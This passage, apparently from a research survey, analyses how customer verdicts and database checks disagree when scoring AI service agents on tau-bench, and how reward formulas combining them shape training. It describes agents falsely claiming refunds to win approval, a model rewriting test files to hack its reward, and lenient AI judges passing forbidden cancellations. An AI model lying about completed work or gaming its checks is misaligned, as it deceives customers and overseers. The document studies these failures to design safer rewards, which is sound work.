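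The agent earned a reward of 1 in 63.6% of the conversations. The participants considered 33% of those conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. They considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful. Those percentages imply the following counts:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant approves | 211 | 127 | 338 |
| Participant disapproves | 104 | 53 | 157 |
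| Total | 315 | 180 | 495 |

The user and database verdicts conflict in 231 conversations, or 47%. They agree in the other 53%, slightly less than the roughly 55% expected by chance given how often each verdict was positive. Participants approved of conversations that failed the database check slightly more often than those that passed. They also rated the agent's efficiency, manner and overall performance nearly the same in both groups.

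### Why the verdicts conflict

Participants couldn't see the final database, so they could be satisfied despite a false claim, a refund to the wrong card or a stop command typed too early. Zhou and colleagues don't break down the 127 approved failures by cause, so it's unclear how many were false claims and how many were slips that a customer wouldn't have minded.

Some participants may also have strayed from their instructions. If a participant accepts a different flight from the one in the answer key, the episode fails even when the agent books that flight correctly. In one airline conversation, a participant who wanted to change a New York–Chicago trip gave the agent the booking number for a Los Angeles–San Francisco trip.

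To limit this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade each participant's role-playing and survey answers, and kept only the conversations that passed. They tested this screen on 51 conversations that one of them had labelled by hand. It accepted 36, and the human label agreed on 34 of those. At that rate, the human would have rejected fewer than 30 of the 495 conversations, too few to explain 127 approved failures. But the screen checked for a reasonable effort at the role, so a participant could pass it and still choose something the key didn't allow.

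Some of the 104 rejections may not be complaints about the agent. Of the conversations where participants chose the survey's policy answer, 81% earned a reward of 1, so the customer accepted the refusal and the database check passed. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the 33% includes these answers. If it does, about 60 of the 104 rejections would be explained refusals, an estimate calculated from the 81% and the published strength of the link between participants' answers and the reward (a Cramér's V of 0.168, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Counting explained refusals as approvals would then lower the rate of conflict from 47% to 37%.

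Faulty answer keys account for another part of the disagreement. The 25 airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty produced 75 of the 495 conversations. Even if all 75 were approved failures, 52 others would need a different explanation, and some of those could come from mistakes in the retail keys. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the audits but point out that their human and simulated customers faced the same tasks. That protects their comparison of people with simulations, but not a comparison of people with the reward, because a customer's correct verdict counts as a disagreement when the key is wrong.

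The 70.6% and 33% are therefore not the error rates of the state check and the customers, respectively. Finding out which was right would require checking the conversations against the service policy and the tool log, which the participants didn't do.

### Simulated customers are kinder and easier

Training runs use simulated customers, so the difference between a model's verdict and a person's also matters. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's survey answers with the participants'. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher on human-likeness, a question with only three possible answers, and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, a question with five. But it was stricter about whether the agent had completed the task, rating it 0.15 points lower on a five-answer question. A reward based on overall satisfaction would therefore include most of the leniency, while one based on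 task completion would avoid it.

The simulated customers also made the tasks easier. GPT-5.2 passed the state check in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% of those with one of the 31 simulated users that Zhou and colleagues tested. Most of the general-purpose models produced higher success rates than people did. These simulated customers were more polite, gave more details early and seldom got annoyed. GPT-4o included a word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and tended to quietly try another approach when the agent made a mistake. In one task, a simulated customer returned an air purifier in three turns, while a person took eight because they gave the agent only what it asked for and couldn't identify the order.

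### Four ways to score the same episode

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how often a model's verdict conflicts with the database. Im ran 90 τ²-bench tasks, 50 from airline and 40 from retail, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as agents and GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated customer. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of four safeguard settings, which makes 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators then scored every episode:

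| Evaluator | What it works from | When it passes an episode |
|---|---|---|
| State check (the benchmark's own scoring) | Final database, required actions and full answer key | Everything matches |
| Transcript judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | Customer's instruction, conversation and tool calls | The model thinks the agent succeeded |
| Transcript judge with policy | The same, plus the service policy | The same |
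| Write check | Log of successful database changes, plus one fact from the key: whether the task calls for any change | A change was needed and happened, or wasn't needed and didn't happen |

Im calls the write check a "boundary evaluator". It runs after the episode, without a language model, using a log of when tools changed records. It doesn't check what the change was. If the kettle customer's refund goes to the wrong card, the write check passes the episode because the task called for a change and one happened.

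Each transcript judge reads the conversation as an outsider, not as the simulated customer, and is given the tool calls, which a simulated customer normally doesn't receive. Its verdict is therefore a stand-in for a user verdict, based on more evidence than the customer would have.

| Pair | Same verdict | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| State check and transcript judge | 56.2% | 49.6–62.7% |
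| State check and write check | 76.1% | 70.0–82.0% |
| Transcript judge and write check | 78.2% | 73.2–82.9% |
| Transcript judge and itself, on a second reading | 98.2% | 97.5–98.8% |

Nearly all the disagreement between the judge and the state check went in one direction. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the state check failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the state check passed. Wrong episodes that the judge approved therefore made up 43% of the total, and correct episodes that it rejected made up less than 1%. The judge almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, so repeating the question would not expose these errors.

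Agreement varied with the tasks and the agent, at 48.8% for GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks and 68.3% for GPT-4.1 on retail tasks. Im also cites Advani's analysis of 9,876 recorded runs from the same benchmark, in which language-model judges were not much better than chance at identifying failed runs, scoring at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The judge's leniency does not necessarily contradict GPT-5.1's strictness on task completion, because a model can be stricter than customers and still miss many errors in the records. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with people, who themselves approved of most failed episodes, while Im compared a weaker model with the database.

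### What reviewers with the policy decided

Im then chose 120 of the episodes, covering the different kinds of disagreement, and two people labelled all of them independently. They had the service policy, the customer's instruction, the full conversation and the tool calls that changed records. They didn't have the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. They answered three questions about each episode:

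- Task: did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly turn down one that wasn't?
- Policy: did the agent comply with the service policy?
- Write decision: did the agent change the records when it should have, and leave them alone when it shouldn't?

Im weighted the episodes so that the results estimate what the reviewers would have decided on all 2,160. In the table below, the first three columns give each evaluator's agreement with the reviewers. The last two split the disagreements about the task by direction, as shares of all episodes.

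| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Write decision | Passed, but reviewers failed it | Failed, but reviewers passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Transcript judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

The state check was closest to the reviewers on the task and on the write decision, but it still had errors in both directions. It failed 46.6% of all episodes, so the reviewers would have overturned about a quarter of its failures (11.2 out of 46.6). They would have overturned about one in eight of its passes. These rates can be set beside the verdicts of customers and the transcript judge:

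| Who judged the episode | Approved, among those the state check failed | Rejected, among those it passed |
|---|---|---|
| People playing the customer, in the study by Zhou and colleagues | 70.6% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as transcript judge, in the study by Im | 92.3% | 1.5% |
| Two reviewers with the policy and tool calls, in the study by Im | about 24% | about 13% |

The studies used different agents and customers and asked somewhat different questions, so the gap between the first and third rows doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the extra evidence. Still, when the database check failed an episode, reviewers who could compare the agent's actions with the policy usually failed it too. In these two domains, when the user approves an episode and the database check fails it, the database is more likely to be right, with perhaps a one in four chance of being wrong.

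The reviewers' labels are also open to dispute. One reviewer was Im and the other was a colleague at the same company. They gave the same answer on 84% of the task questions, 75% of the write decisions and 65% of the policy questions. They then agreed on a clearer policy criterion, under which an agent still complied if it corrected its own mistake before the end, and answered the policy question again. Agreement rose only to 74%. They disagreed about something in 62 of the 120 episodes and settled those cases by discussion. When Im repeated the comparison using only the labels on which the reviewers had independently agreed, the main results held for the task and the write decision, but the ranking of the evaluators on policy changed.

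On policy compliance, all four evaluators agreed with the reviewers less often than a rule that always answered "compliant", which would have agreed 68.8% of the time. The state check agreed only 65.3% of the time, even though the reviewers judged compliance by how the episode ended. An agent can also break a rule and still leave the right records, as in the return that an agent accepts without reading the delivery date. Rabinovich and colleagues, whom Im cites, looked for such violations in the same airline tasks and found them in 8 to 17% of the tool calls that change records, even when the final database matched the key.

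### Forbidden changes in polite conversations

The transcript judge was worst at catching forbidden changes. In one of Im's episodes, a customer asked for a cancellation that the airline's policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled the reservation anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The state check failed the episode, but the judge passed it.

The labelled sample contained 11 episodes like this. Both versions of the judge passed all 11, while the state check and the write check caught every one. The write check could not have missed any, because it flags every change that the answer key doesn't call for, and Im counted only episodes in which the agent had made such a change and the reviewers had rejected the write decision.

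The wider set of 53 episodes with a wrong write decision is a fairer test, because it includes needed changes that the agent didn't make and changes with the wrong content. The state check caught 40 of them and the write check 24. The transcript judge caught eight, or nine when it had the policy. In 25 of the 29 that the write check missed, the task needed a change and the agent made one, but got its content or timing wrong. The write check gave few false alarms, failing six of the 67 episodes where the reviewers approved the write decision.

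Im repeated the test with stronger judges. The first runs had cut long transcripts short, so these gave each model the full text.

| Evaluator | Agreement with reviewers on the task | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
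| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| State check | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Moving from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 made almost no difference. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, did better but still passed six forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the reviewers considered correct on every question, so the policy made it stricter without making it better at telling good episodes from bad ones.

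Changing the judge could therefore reverse the kind of error in the agent's reward. With GPT-4.1 mini, an agent could make a forbidden change and lose almost no reward. With GPT-5.6 Sol and the policy, it would lose most of the reward for correct work. All the judges come from one company and used one basic prompt, so other models or prompts might do better. Im also found no significant difference between the write check and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, but with only 120 labelled episodes, that doesn't show that the two are equally good.

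### A safeguard can cause the disagreement

The safeguard, which was meant to stop forbidden changes before they happened, had four settings. In the first, it was off. In the second, GPT-4.1 mini checked each proposed change against the policy and recorded any objection, but the change still went ahead. The third also gave the agent up to two chances to correct a rejected change. If those corrections failed, the fourth blocked the change and ended the episode.

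Without safeguards, the agents made changes in tasks that called for none in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). Of these, 58 were in airline tasks, probably because the airline policy has more conditions that require the agent to refuse. The full set of safeguards didn't significantly reduce these changes. When Im paired GPT-4.1's runs of the same retail task and scored them with the write check, only the run without safeguards succeeded in 17 pairs and only the run with them succeeded in four, but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for multiple tests.

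Judging from the logs, one reason may be that the safeguard model received only the first 800 characters of each message, including tool results. In one retail episode, the agent proposed a legitimate change to a pending order, but the order's status began at character 950. The safeguard model rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing it received confirmed that the order was pending, and the system then ended the episode. The run failed the state check because the order was unchanged, but the transcript judge passed it because the conversation was polite.

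The agent had done its job, but a bug in the safeguard had stopped it. In a log that showed only the two verdicts, this case would appear as approved but wrong, and a developer might conclude that the agent had fooled the judge.

### Repairs that never happened

In telecom tasks, the simulated customer's own actions on the phone are another source of error. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested how well simulated customers perform these actions, keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent and trying seven models as the customer on 375 τ-bench-family tasks.

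This measure is of how well the simulated customer follows its instructions, not how well the agent does the task. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the customer's private instruction and the benchmark's rules for simulated users. One rule requires the customer to wait until the agent asks before giving information. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and decided whether the customer had met the criteria. A customer could meet them all while the agent failed the task, or miss some while the agent succeeded.

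In 24.4% of the episodes where the agent earned a reward of 1, the simulated customer committed at least one violation. The most common was volunteering information too early, which barely changed the agent's reward but saved it about one tool call per successful episode. Changing the customer model also moved GPT-5.5's average reward from 0.644 to 0.796. The measured rate of disagreement may therefore change when a developer replaces either the simulated customer or the agent.

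Jain and Sandhu also compared the customer's recorded tool calls in telecom with the phone changes the answer key expected the customer to make. Of 658 runs, 54 lacked at least one required change. In 23 of those, the customer had passed every criterion that applied to it. In 20, it had passed a criterion that directly concerned the missing change.

This rate measures how often a capable model, grading from a written record, gave a customer full marks despite a missing action. It doesn't measure customer approval, because nobody asked the simulated customers for their opinion. Jain and Sandhu describe a conversation that shows how easily this can happen. The customer wrote that it was turning off airplane mode and waiting a moment, but it never called the tool, and the phone's later readings still showed airplane mode on. The agent still earned full reward.

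## How can the two signals be combined, and what does each formula reward?

GRPO needs a single reward for each episode, so a developer has to decide what that reward should be when the two signals conflict. In Im's study, that choice would have set the reward for the 43% of episodes that passed the transcript judge but failed the state check.

### What each rule pays

Let u be the user verdict and s the state check, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The simplest rules are:

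- The product is u × s.
- The minimum is the smaller of u and s.
- The weighted sum is w·u + (1 − w)·s, where w is the weight on the verdict, between 0 and 1.
- The state gate with a bonus is s(1 + 0.25u) / 1.25. An episode earns nothing unless the records are right. Approval then adds a quarter, and dividing by 1.25 keeps the maximum at 1.

| Rule | User rejects, records wrong | User approves, records wrong | User rejects, records correct | User approves, records correct |
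|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| State gate with bonus | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The product and the minimum differ only when both signals are graded rather than pass/fail. Suppose the database check gives 0.8 because four of five facts are right, and the customer's rating is 0.6. The product is 0.48 and the minimum is 0.6. Fixing the fifth fact raises the product to 0.6 but leaves the minimum at 0.6, so an agent rewarded by the minimum can gain here only by improving the customer's rating.

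The effect of a formula also depends on who gives the verdict. Im's transcript judge rarely rejected an episode that passed the state check, so multiplying by its verdict would have given almost the same rewards as the state check alone. An equally weighted sum would have given half the full reward to every episode that failed the state check but was approved by the judge. The people who played customers for Zhou and colleagues were much stricter. Multiplying by their verdicts would have rewarded 211 of the 495 conversations, compared with 315 for the state check alone.

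### When a false claim pays

A weighted sum lets a happy customer make up for wrong records. Suppose the kettle task is hard for the agent. It can attempt the return honestly, or it can skip the work and write "your refund is done". An honest attempt leaves the right records with probability q and wins approval with probability a. A false claim wins approval with probability b and never leaves the right records. On average they earn:

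honest attempt: w·a + (1 − w)·q

false claim: w·b

The false claim earns more when w(b − a) is greater than (1 − w)q. If b is greater than a, this is the same as:

w / (1 − w) > q / (b − a)

Suppose q = 0.3, a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, which are invented but plausible values for a weak agent and a trusting customer. The right-hand side is then 0.75, so a false claim earns more reward than an honest attempt when w is above about 0.43. With equal weights, the false claim earns 0.45 and the honest attempt 0.40.

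The threshold depends on how good the agent is at the task. Keeping a and b fixed for simplicity:

| Chance that honest work succeeds (q) | Weight on the verdict above which lying pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.60 |

A weight that is safe on easy tasks can be unsafe on hard ones, and most tasks are hard for a model early in training.

This threshold only determines when an agent gains by skipping the work. An agent that tries, fails and then claims success gains from the lie whenever the user's verdict has any weight above zero, because the records are already wrong and the user's approval is the only reward still available.

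A small weight w on the simulated user's verdict also gives less protection against false claims when the GRPO implementation divides by the standard deviation. Suppose none of the eight runs in a group gets the records right. Six admit the failure, and two convince the customer that the refund went through. Each false claim earns w and each honest run earns 0. After the division, each false claim scores about +1.73 and each honest run −0.58, whether w is 0.01 or 0.5. If the two signals are multiplied instead, all eight runs earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

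Multiplying the two signals removes the incentive to lie, because a false claim earns b × 0 = 0 however convincing it is. An honest attempt that succeeds 30% of the time, with the customer approving 80% of the successes, earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on average. But lying and failing honestly both earn 0, so an agent that has already failed has no reason to admit it. A developer could subtract a penalty when the customer approves an episode that fails the state check, but this would also punish episodes that the check wrongly failed, and Im's reviewers overturned about a quarter of the check's failures.

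### Where a weight could come from

Researchers were fitting weights like these to data long before language models. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to score telephone dialogue systems:

performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures how often the information exchanged matched an answer key, corrected for chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings, and N puts all the measures on a common scale. The weights come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings. In a worked example with 16 invented users, task success got a weight of 0.40 and repairs got 0.78. The less accurate agent scored higher (0.44 against −0.44) because it needed fewer repairs, though the difference fell just short of significance. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to other agents or tasks, and treated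 the additive form as an assumption that later data might overturn. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the method's accuracy varied widely between systems and that it could not distinguish between groups of users.

PARADISE fits its weights to predict user satisfaction, so they can only reflect what users noticed. A customer who can't see the gift card balance won't give a lower rating when the agent falsely claims to have issued a refund, so the regression would give the database records too little weight. Ignoring satisfaction has a drawback too. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011) reports that training NJFun, a spoken dialogue system, on task completion improved that measure, but several of the ratings users gave afterwards showed no statistically significant change.

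### A direct test of product against sum

Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Right in the Right Way*, 2026) compared the two formulas in training, though not with service agents. Their hard signal came from a program that tested the model's answer. Their soft signal came from a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish the trained model's answers from demonstrations and estimates the probability that an answer is a demonstration.

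On one task, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target. It returned a file with its solution and a copy of the test file, and the program ran the returned test file, so the model could earn the reward by rewriting the test. Training on the program's result alone led to hacked answers more than 96% of the time. Multiplying that result by the discriminator's probability cut the rate to 1%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations were hacks. The product fell to zero once the discriminator recognized the hack. When Damani and colleagues added the two signals instead, hacked answers kept earning a positive reward because the program still gave them its full point.

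On a second task, fixing bugs in Python programs, the choice of formula made little difference. The discriminator there gave higher scores to small edits like those people make, and small edits didn't conflict with passing the tests. This suggests that the formula matters most when the signals conflict.

In the number task, the hard check was easy to fool and the soft signal caught the cheating, whereas in customer service the simulated customer is usually easier to fool. A product works the same way in both cases, since one signal that catches the problem is enough to lower the reward. But Damani and colleagues tested only an equal sum, so their result doesn't show how a sum with a small weight on the soft signal would perform. An ablation in *VeriGate* (2026), on training models with step-by-step feedback, similarly found that using the final result as a gate worked better than adding it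 to the feedback at a fixed weight.

### What a product costs

Multiplying the two signals gives a reward of 1 only if the customer approves and the database check passes, so a correct episode earns 0 whenever the customer mistakenly rejects it. This matters most when correct episodes are rare, because the model learns nothing from a group in which no run earns a reward. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) notes the same limit for agents trained on a verified outcome.

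If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that all eight runs fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If the simulated customer wrongly rejects a fifth of the correct runs, only 4% of runs earn the reward, and the chance that all eight earn no reward rises to 0.96⁸, or 72%.

| Success rate | Groups with no reward, state check alone | Groups with no reward, product with a fifth wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
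| 2% | 85% | 88% |
| 5% | 66% | 72% |
| 10% | 43% | 51% |
| 30% | 6% | 11% |

At a 5% success rate, a developer would need about a fifth more groups to get the same number of groups containing any reward. That increase is noticeable but manageable, provided the rejections are random.

One remedy for sparse rewards is to give partial credit to failures. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a correct answer gets full credit for its intermediate steps and a wrong answer gets a quarter. The multiplier is:

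g = η + (1 − η)·Y

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and η is 0.25. The model can still learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, and the weights ensure that a correct answer in the right format always earns more than a wrong one. This works because programs check the steps. If a service agent received a quarter of the credit for customer approval after a wrong refund, it would again have an incentive to lie. Ranking correct episodes higher wouldn't help in a group that has none. Partial credit is safer if it comes from the records, such as a share of the reward for each correct fact. No experiment cited here has tried this with service agents.

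Rejections that aren't random do more harm. In the 45-day kettle task, a customer who answers only yes or no will probably reject the correct refusal. Here are four possible endings:

| What the agent does | u | s | Product | Equal sum | State gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the 30-day limit and changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Never answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Writes "your $65 refund is done" and calls no tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
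| Makes the forbidden refund | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The false claim earns full marks under every rule because the database looks as it should after a refusal. The product is the worst of the three here because it gives the honest refusal zero. The state gate gives the refusal a much higher reward, but if seven runs refuse honestly and one lies, standardizing the rewards gives the lie about +2.65 and each refusal about −0.38 under all three rules. This follows from the formulas, and it would affect any task whose correct ending leaves the records unchanged, like many of τ²-bench's airline tasks.

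Changing the signals can fix this, but changing the formula can't. If the simulated customer is asked the five-way question and the developer counts the policy answer as approval, the honest refusal earns 1 under every rule and silence earns less. The false claim of a refund would still earn as much as the refusal. To catch it, the developer has to add a statement about the conversation to the answer key, such as "the agent did not say that it had made a refund", and have a language model check it.

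Ratings can also be used to penalize poor answers that pass automatic checks. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes doing this when training a model to follow instructions, with ratings from a reward model, a model that scores quality. The developers' best version set the minimum acceptable score separately for each prompt, as the average score of eight answers from a larger model. A service agent's developer could likewise compare the customer's rating with the rating that a good refusal usually gets on the same task, though this is untested.

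### A cap on wrong records

Instead of fixing a weight, a developer can train the agent to win as much approval as possible while keeping the share of episodes with wrong records below a cap δ. The usual method charges a price λ for each wrong episode, so the reward becomes:

u − λ(1 − s)

Training raises λ while the share of wrong episodes is above the cap and lowers it when the share is below. Adding λ to this reward and dividing by 1 + λ gives a weighted sum with w = 1 / (1 + λ), which ranks episodes in the same order. For example, λ = 4 gives the row for w = 0.2 in the first table. Enforcing the cap is therefore equivalent to using a weighted sum whose weight changes during training. With the probabilities used earlier, skipping the work and lying no longer earns more expected reward than doing the work once λ is above (b − a) / q, which is about 1.33.

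Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, used a cap like this at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Their cap was on compensation, not on wrong records. Agents dealt with simulated customers whose food had arrived late, damaged or incomplete, and they could offer a voucher. The simulated customer rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the aim was to issue vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. These are the results for their smaller model:

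| Price on vouchers | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted by a simple rule | 34.5% | not stated |
| Adjusted by a controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The controller sets the penalty from the current excess over the cap, the accumulated past excess and the latest change. It nearly met the cap. The fixed penalty reduced vouchers more than necessary, and satisfaction was lowest with it. The differences in satisfaction are small, though. The controller's score varied by about 0.10 between repeated tests, and the comparison includes only one fixed penalty.

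A cap suits vouchers better than lies about refunds, because a company may be happy to give vouchers to 30% of customers but doesn't want to lie to any of them. A cap applies to the average, so an agent could meet a 5% limit by doing the easy tasks well and lying on the hard ones. The cap also has to be achievable. If honest work succeeds only 30% of the time, the penalty rises to the developer's maximum and the simulated user's approval hardly affects the reward. The cap must also allow for errors in the state check. In Im's study, reviewers accepted 11.2% of all episodes even though the check had failed them, so a cap below that level would have pushed the agent to change work that the reviewers thought was right.

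### Leaving out the disagreements

Developers of earlier telephone systems often trained only on conversations where the two signals agreed. In *Learning from Real Users* (2015), Su, Vandyke and colleagues paid people to call a restaurant information system with a set task, but at least 20% of the time the callers didn't follow it exactly. A caller might forget to ask for the address, so the objective check failed a system that had answered every question. To avoid punishing the system for this, the researchers discarded conversations where the caller's verdict and the check differed. *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) used the same filter.

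The filter discards many conversations. The 2015 experiment needed about 850 conversations to get 500 usable ones, and a later experiment in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) needed about 700. Late in training, callers judged 85.0% of conversations with the filtered system successful, compared with 90.7% for a system trained on callers' verdicts alone. That comparison favours the second system, because the callers' verdict was both its training reward and the test.

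For a service agent, the filter has a different weakness, which is that it drops runs where the customer and the database disagree. In the earlier group of eight runs, with three real refunds, two false claims and three mistaken refusals, a product scores each false claim −0.375 after subtracting the group average. The filter drops both false claims, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. An equal sum has the same effect in this group, since a false claim earns 0.5 and the average is also 0.5. The filter would also drop every correct refusal that the customer disliked, so the agent would learn nothing from the conversations where refusing well matters most.

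### Matching the rule to the errors

The best rule depends on which signal tends to be wrong, and how. Most of these recommendations are reasoning from the formulas and from evidence in neighbouring fields:

| Main source of error | Rule that fits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The customer believes false claims, and the state check catches them | Product or state gate | The formulas, plus the number task of Damani and colleagues, where the roles were reversed |
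| The customer rejects correct episodes more or less at random | State gate with a small bonus | Reasoning only |
| The customer rejects correct refusals | Change the question to the customer first, then use a gate | Reasoning only |
| Customers stray from their instructions | Drop the disagreements, or rerun those tasks | Researchers used the filter with paid callers, but it discarded about 30–40% of the conversations |
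| The state check fails valid endings that the answer key lacks | Repair the key; until then, drop these tasks | Reasoning only |
| Agents please customers with something that is acceptable in moderation | Cap with an adjusted price | The voucher experiment of Gao and colleagues |

Giving the verdict a small weight lets a valid ending earn some reward when a faulty answer key rejects it, but a successful lie earns the same reward, because u is 1 and s is 0 in both cases.

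None of these rules helps when both signals are wrong in the same episode, as when the key requires a forbidden cancellation and the customer is delighted to get it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this problem for any fixed check that accepts some wrong answers. The average reward is the share of correct answers plus the share of accepted errors, so it can rise while correctness falls if accepted errors increase by more than correct answers decrease. Accepted errors can also reinforce themselves, because they influence the next update more as they become more common.

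Moya and colleagues prove that these errors can't be detected from the training record. The prompts, answers and rewards look the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so collecting more of them doesn't help. They propose auditing a sample of accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In experiments on simple decision problems and a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. Their theory assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer, which isn't true when the check is a product of signals that includes a customer's opinion. The point about the record still applies to any fixed formula, because a product of two signals is itself a check.

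Im's data give a rough idea of how much an audit could find. In 7.0% of all episodes, the state check passed work that reviewers with the service policy would have failed. The transcript judge rejected fewer than 1% of all episodes, so both signals approved such work in at least 6% of them. Multiplying the two signals would have given those episodes full reward.

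## What happened when agents were trained on user reactions and outcomes together?

We can work out which behaviour a reward favours from its formula, but we have to train an agent to find out how much of that behaviour it learns. The natural baseline is an agent trained on outcomes alone. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained such an agent in conversations with a customer simulated by GPT-4o. The agent's tools changed a working database. An episode earned 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and the simulated customer's reactions did not count toward the reward.

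They trained three sizes of the open Qwen3 model, first on about 2,000 example conversations and then with GRPO on 165 τ-bench tasks, with eight runs per task. These are the τ²-bench success rates of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters:

| Stage | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| After the example conversations | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
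| After reinforcement learning on outcomes | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% |

Telecom is the fairest test, because the reinforcement learning used only retail and airline tasks. Training on example conversations made the model worse at telecom, and reinforcement learning then recovered the loss and added 3.5 points. The retail and airline gains are larger, but τ²-bench's versions of those domains are revisions of the ones the agent was trained on.

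Zhao and colleagues also removed τ-bench's check for required information, because they found that it got in the way of learning to use the tools. The reward was therefore not based on anything the agent said. Under this rule, the silent agent from the audit by Zhu and colleagues would pass at least 40% of the airline tasks, since an agent can now pass a task that requires no record changes without giving an answer. The trained agents don't seem to have drifted towards silence, as their conversations grew longer early in training and then settled at 21 to 23 turns.

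If the agent clearly asks for the order number, explains the return well and then refunds the $65 to the wrong card, an outcome reward discourages all three steps equally.

### A value for each reaction

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tried to use the customer's next message to separate the good steps from the bad ones. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, divides an episode into segments, each made up of everything the agent writes and does between two customer messages.

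DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the simulated customer and writes its next message and a private label in the same output. The label, chosen from a fixed list, describes what the customer is doing, such as confirming or challenging a proposal. The agent receives only the message. After the episode, a program converts each label to +1, 0 or −1 and assigns that value to the segment just before it. The last column below gives each label's share of 154,219 segments in one training run.

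| Label | What the customer does | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal piece | Gives a fact the agent asked for | +1 | 36.5% |
| Confirm | Agrees to the proposed action | +1 | 31.9% |
| Close | Ends the conversation because the goal is met | +1 | 8.1% |
| Be vague | Stays unsure or holds something back | 0 | 12.4% |
| Invalid | The output was malformed | 0 | 2.1% |
| Ask clarification | Asks the agent to explain | −1 | 4.2% |
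| Challenge solution | Pushes back on the proposal | −1 | 2.8% |
| Change mind | Turns to a different need | −1 | 2.0% |

The program infers progress or friction from what the customer does next, so these values aren't user verdicts in the sense used so far, where the customer judges the agent's work. Like those verdicts, they are limited because the simulated customer doesn't see the agent's tool calls or their results.

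Training uses GRPO with eight runs per task and computes two scores. The outcome score compares a run's result R (0 or 1) with the group:

Aᵒ = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

The reaction score does the same for the values f at one position in the conversation, such as the second segment of every run that got that far:

Aᵖ = (f − average at that position) / standard deviation at that position

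Every word and tool call in the segment then gets the sum, with a weight λ of 0.5 on the reaction:

A = Aᵒ + λ·Aᵖ

Suppose three of eight kettle runs succeed. At the second segment, six customers hand over the order number and two ask the agent what it means. The segment's score is then approximately:

| | Customer gives the order number | Customer asks what the agent means |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | +1.58 | +0.42 |
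| Run fails | −0.49 | −1.64 |

In a failed run, the clear question still gets a negative score, but a much less negative one than the confusing question. If all eight runs fail, the outcome score is zero and the total depends only on the user's reactions, so the clear question gets +0.29 and the confusing one gets −0.87.

### Large gains, mostly in telecom

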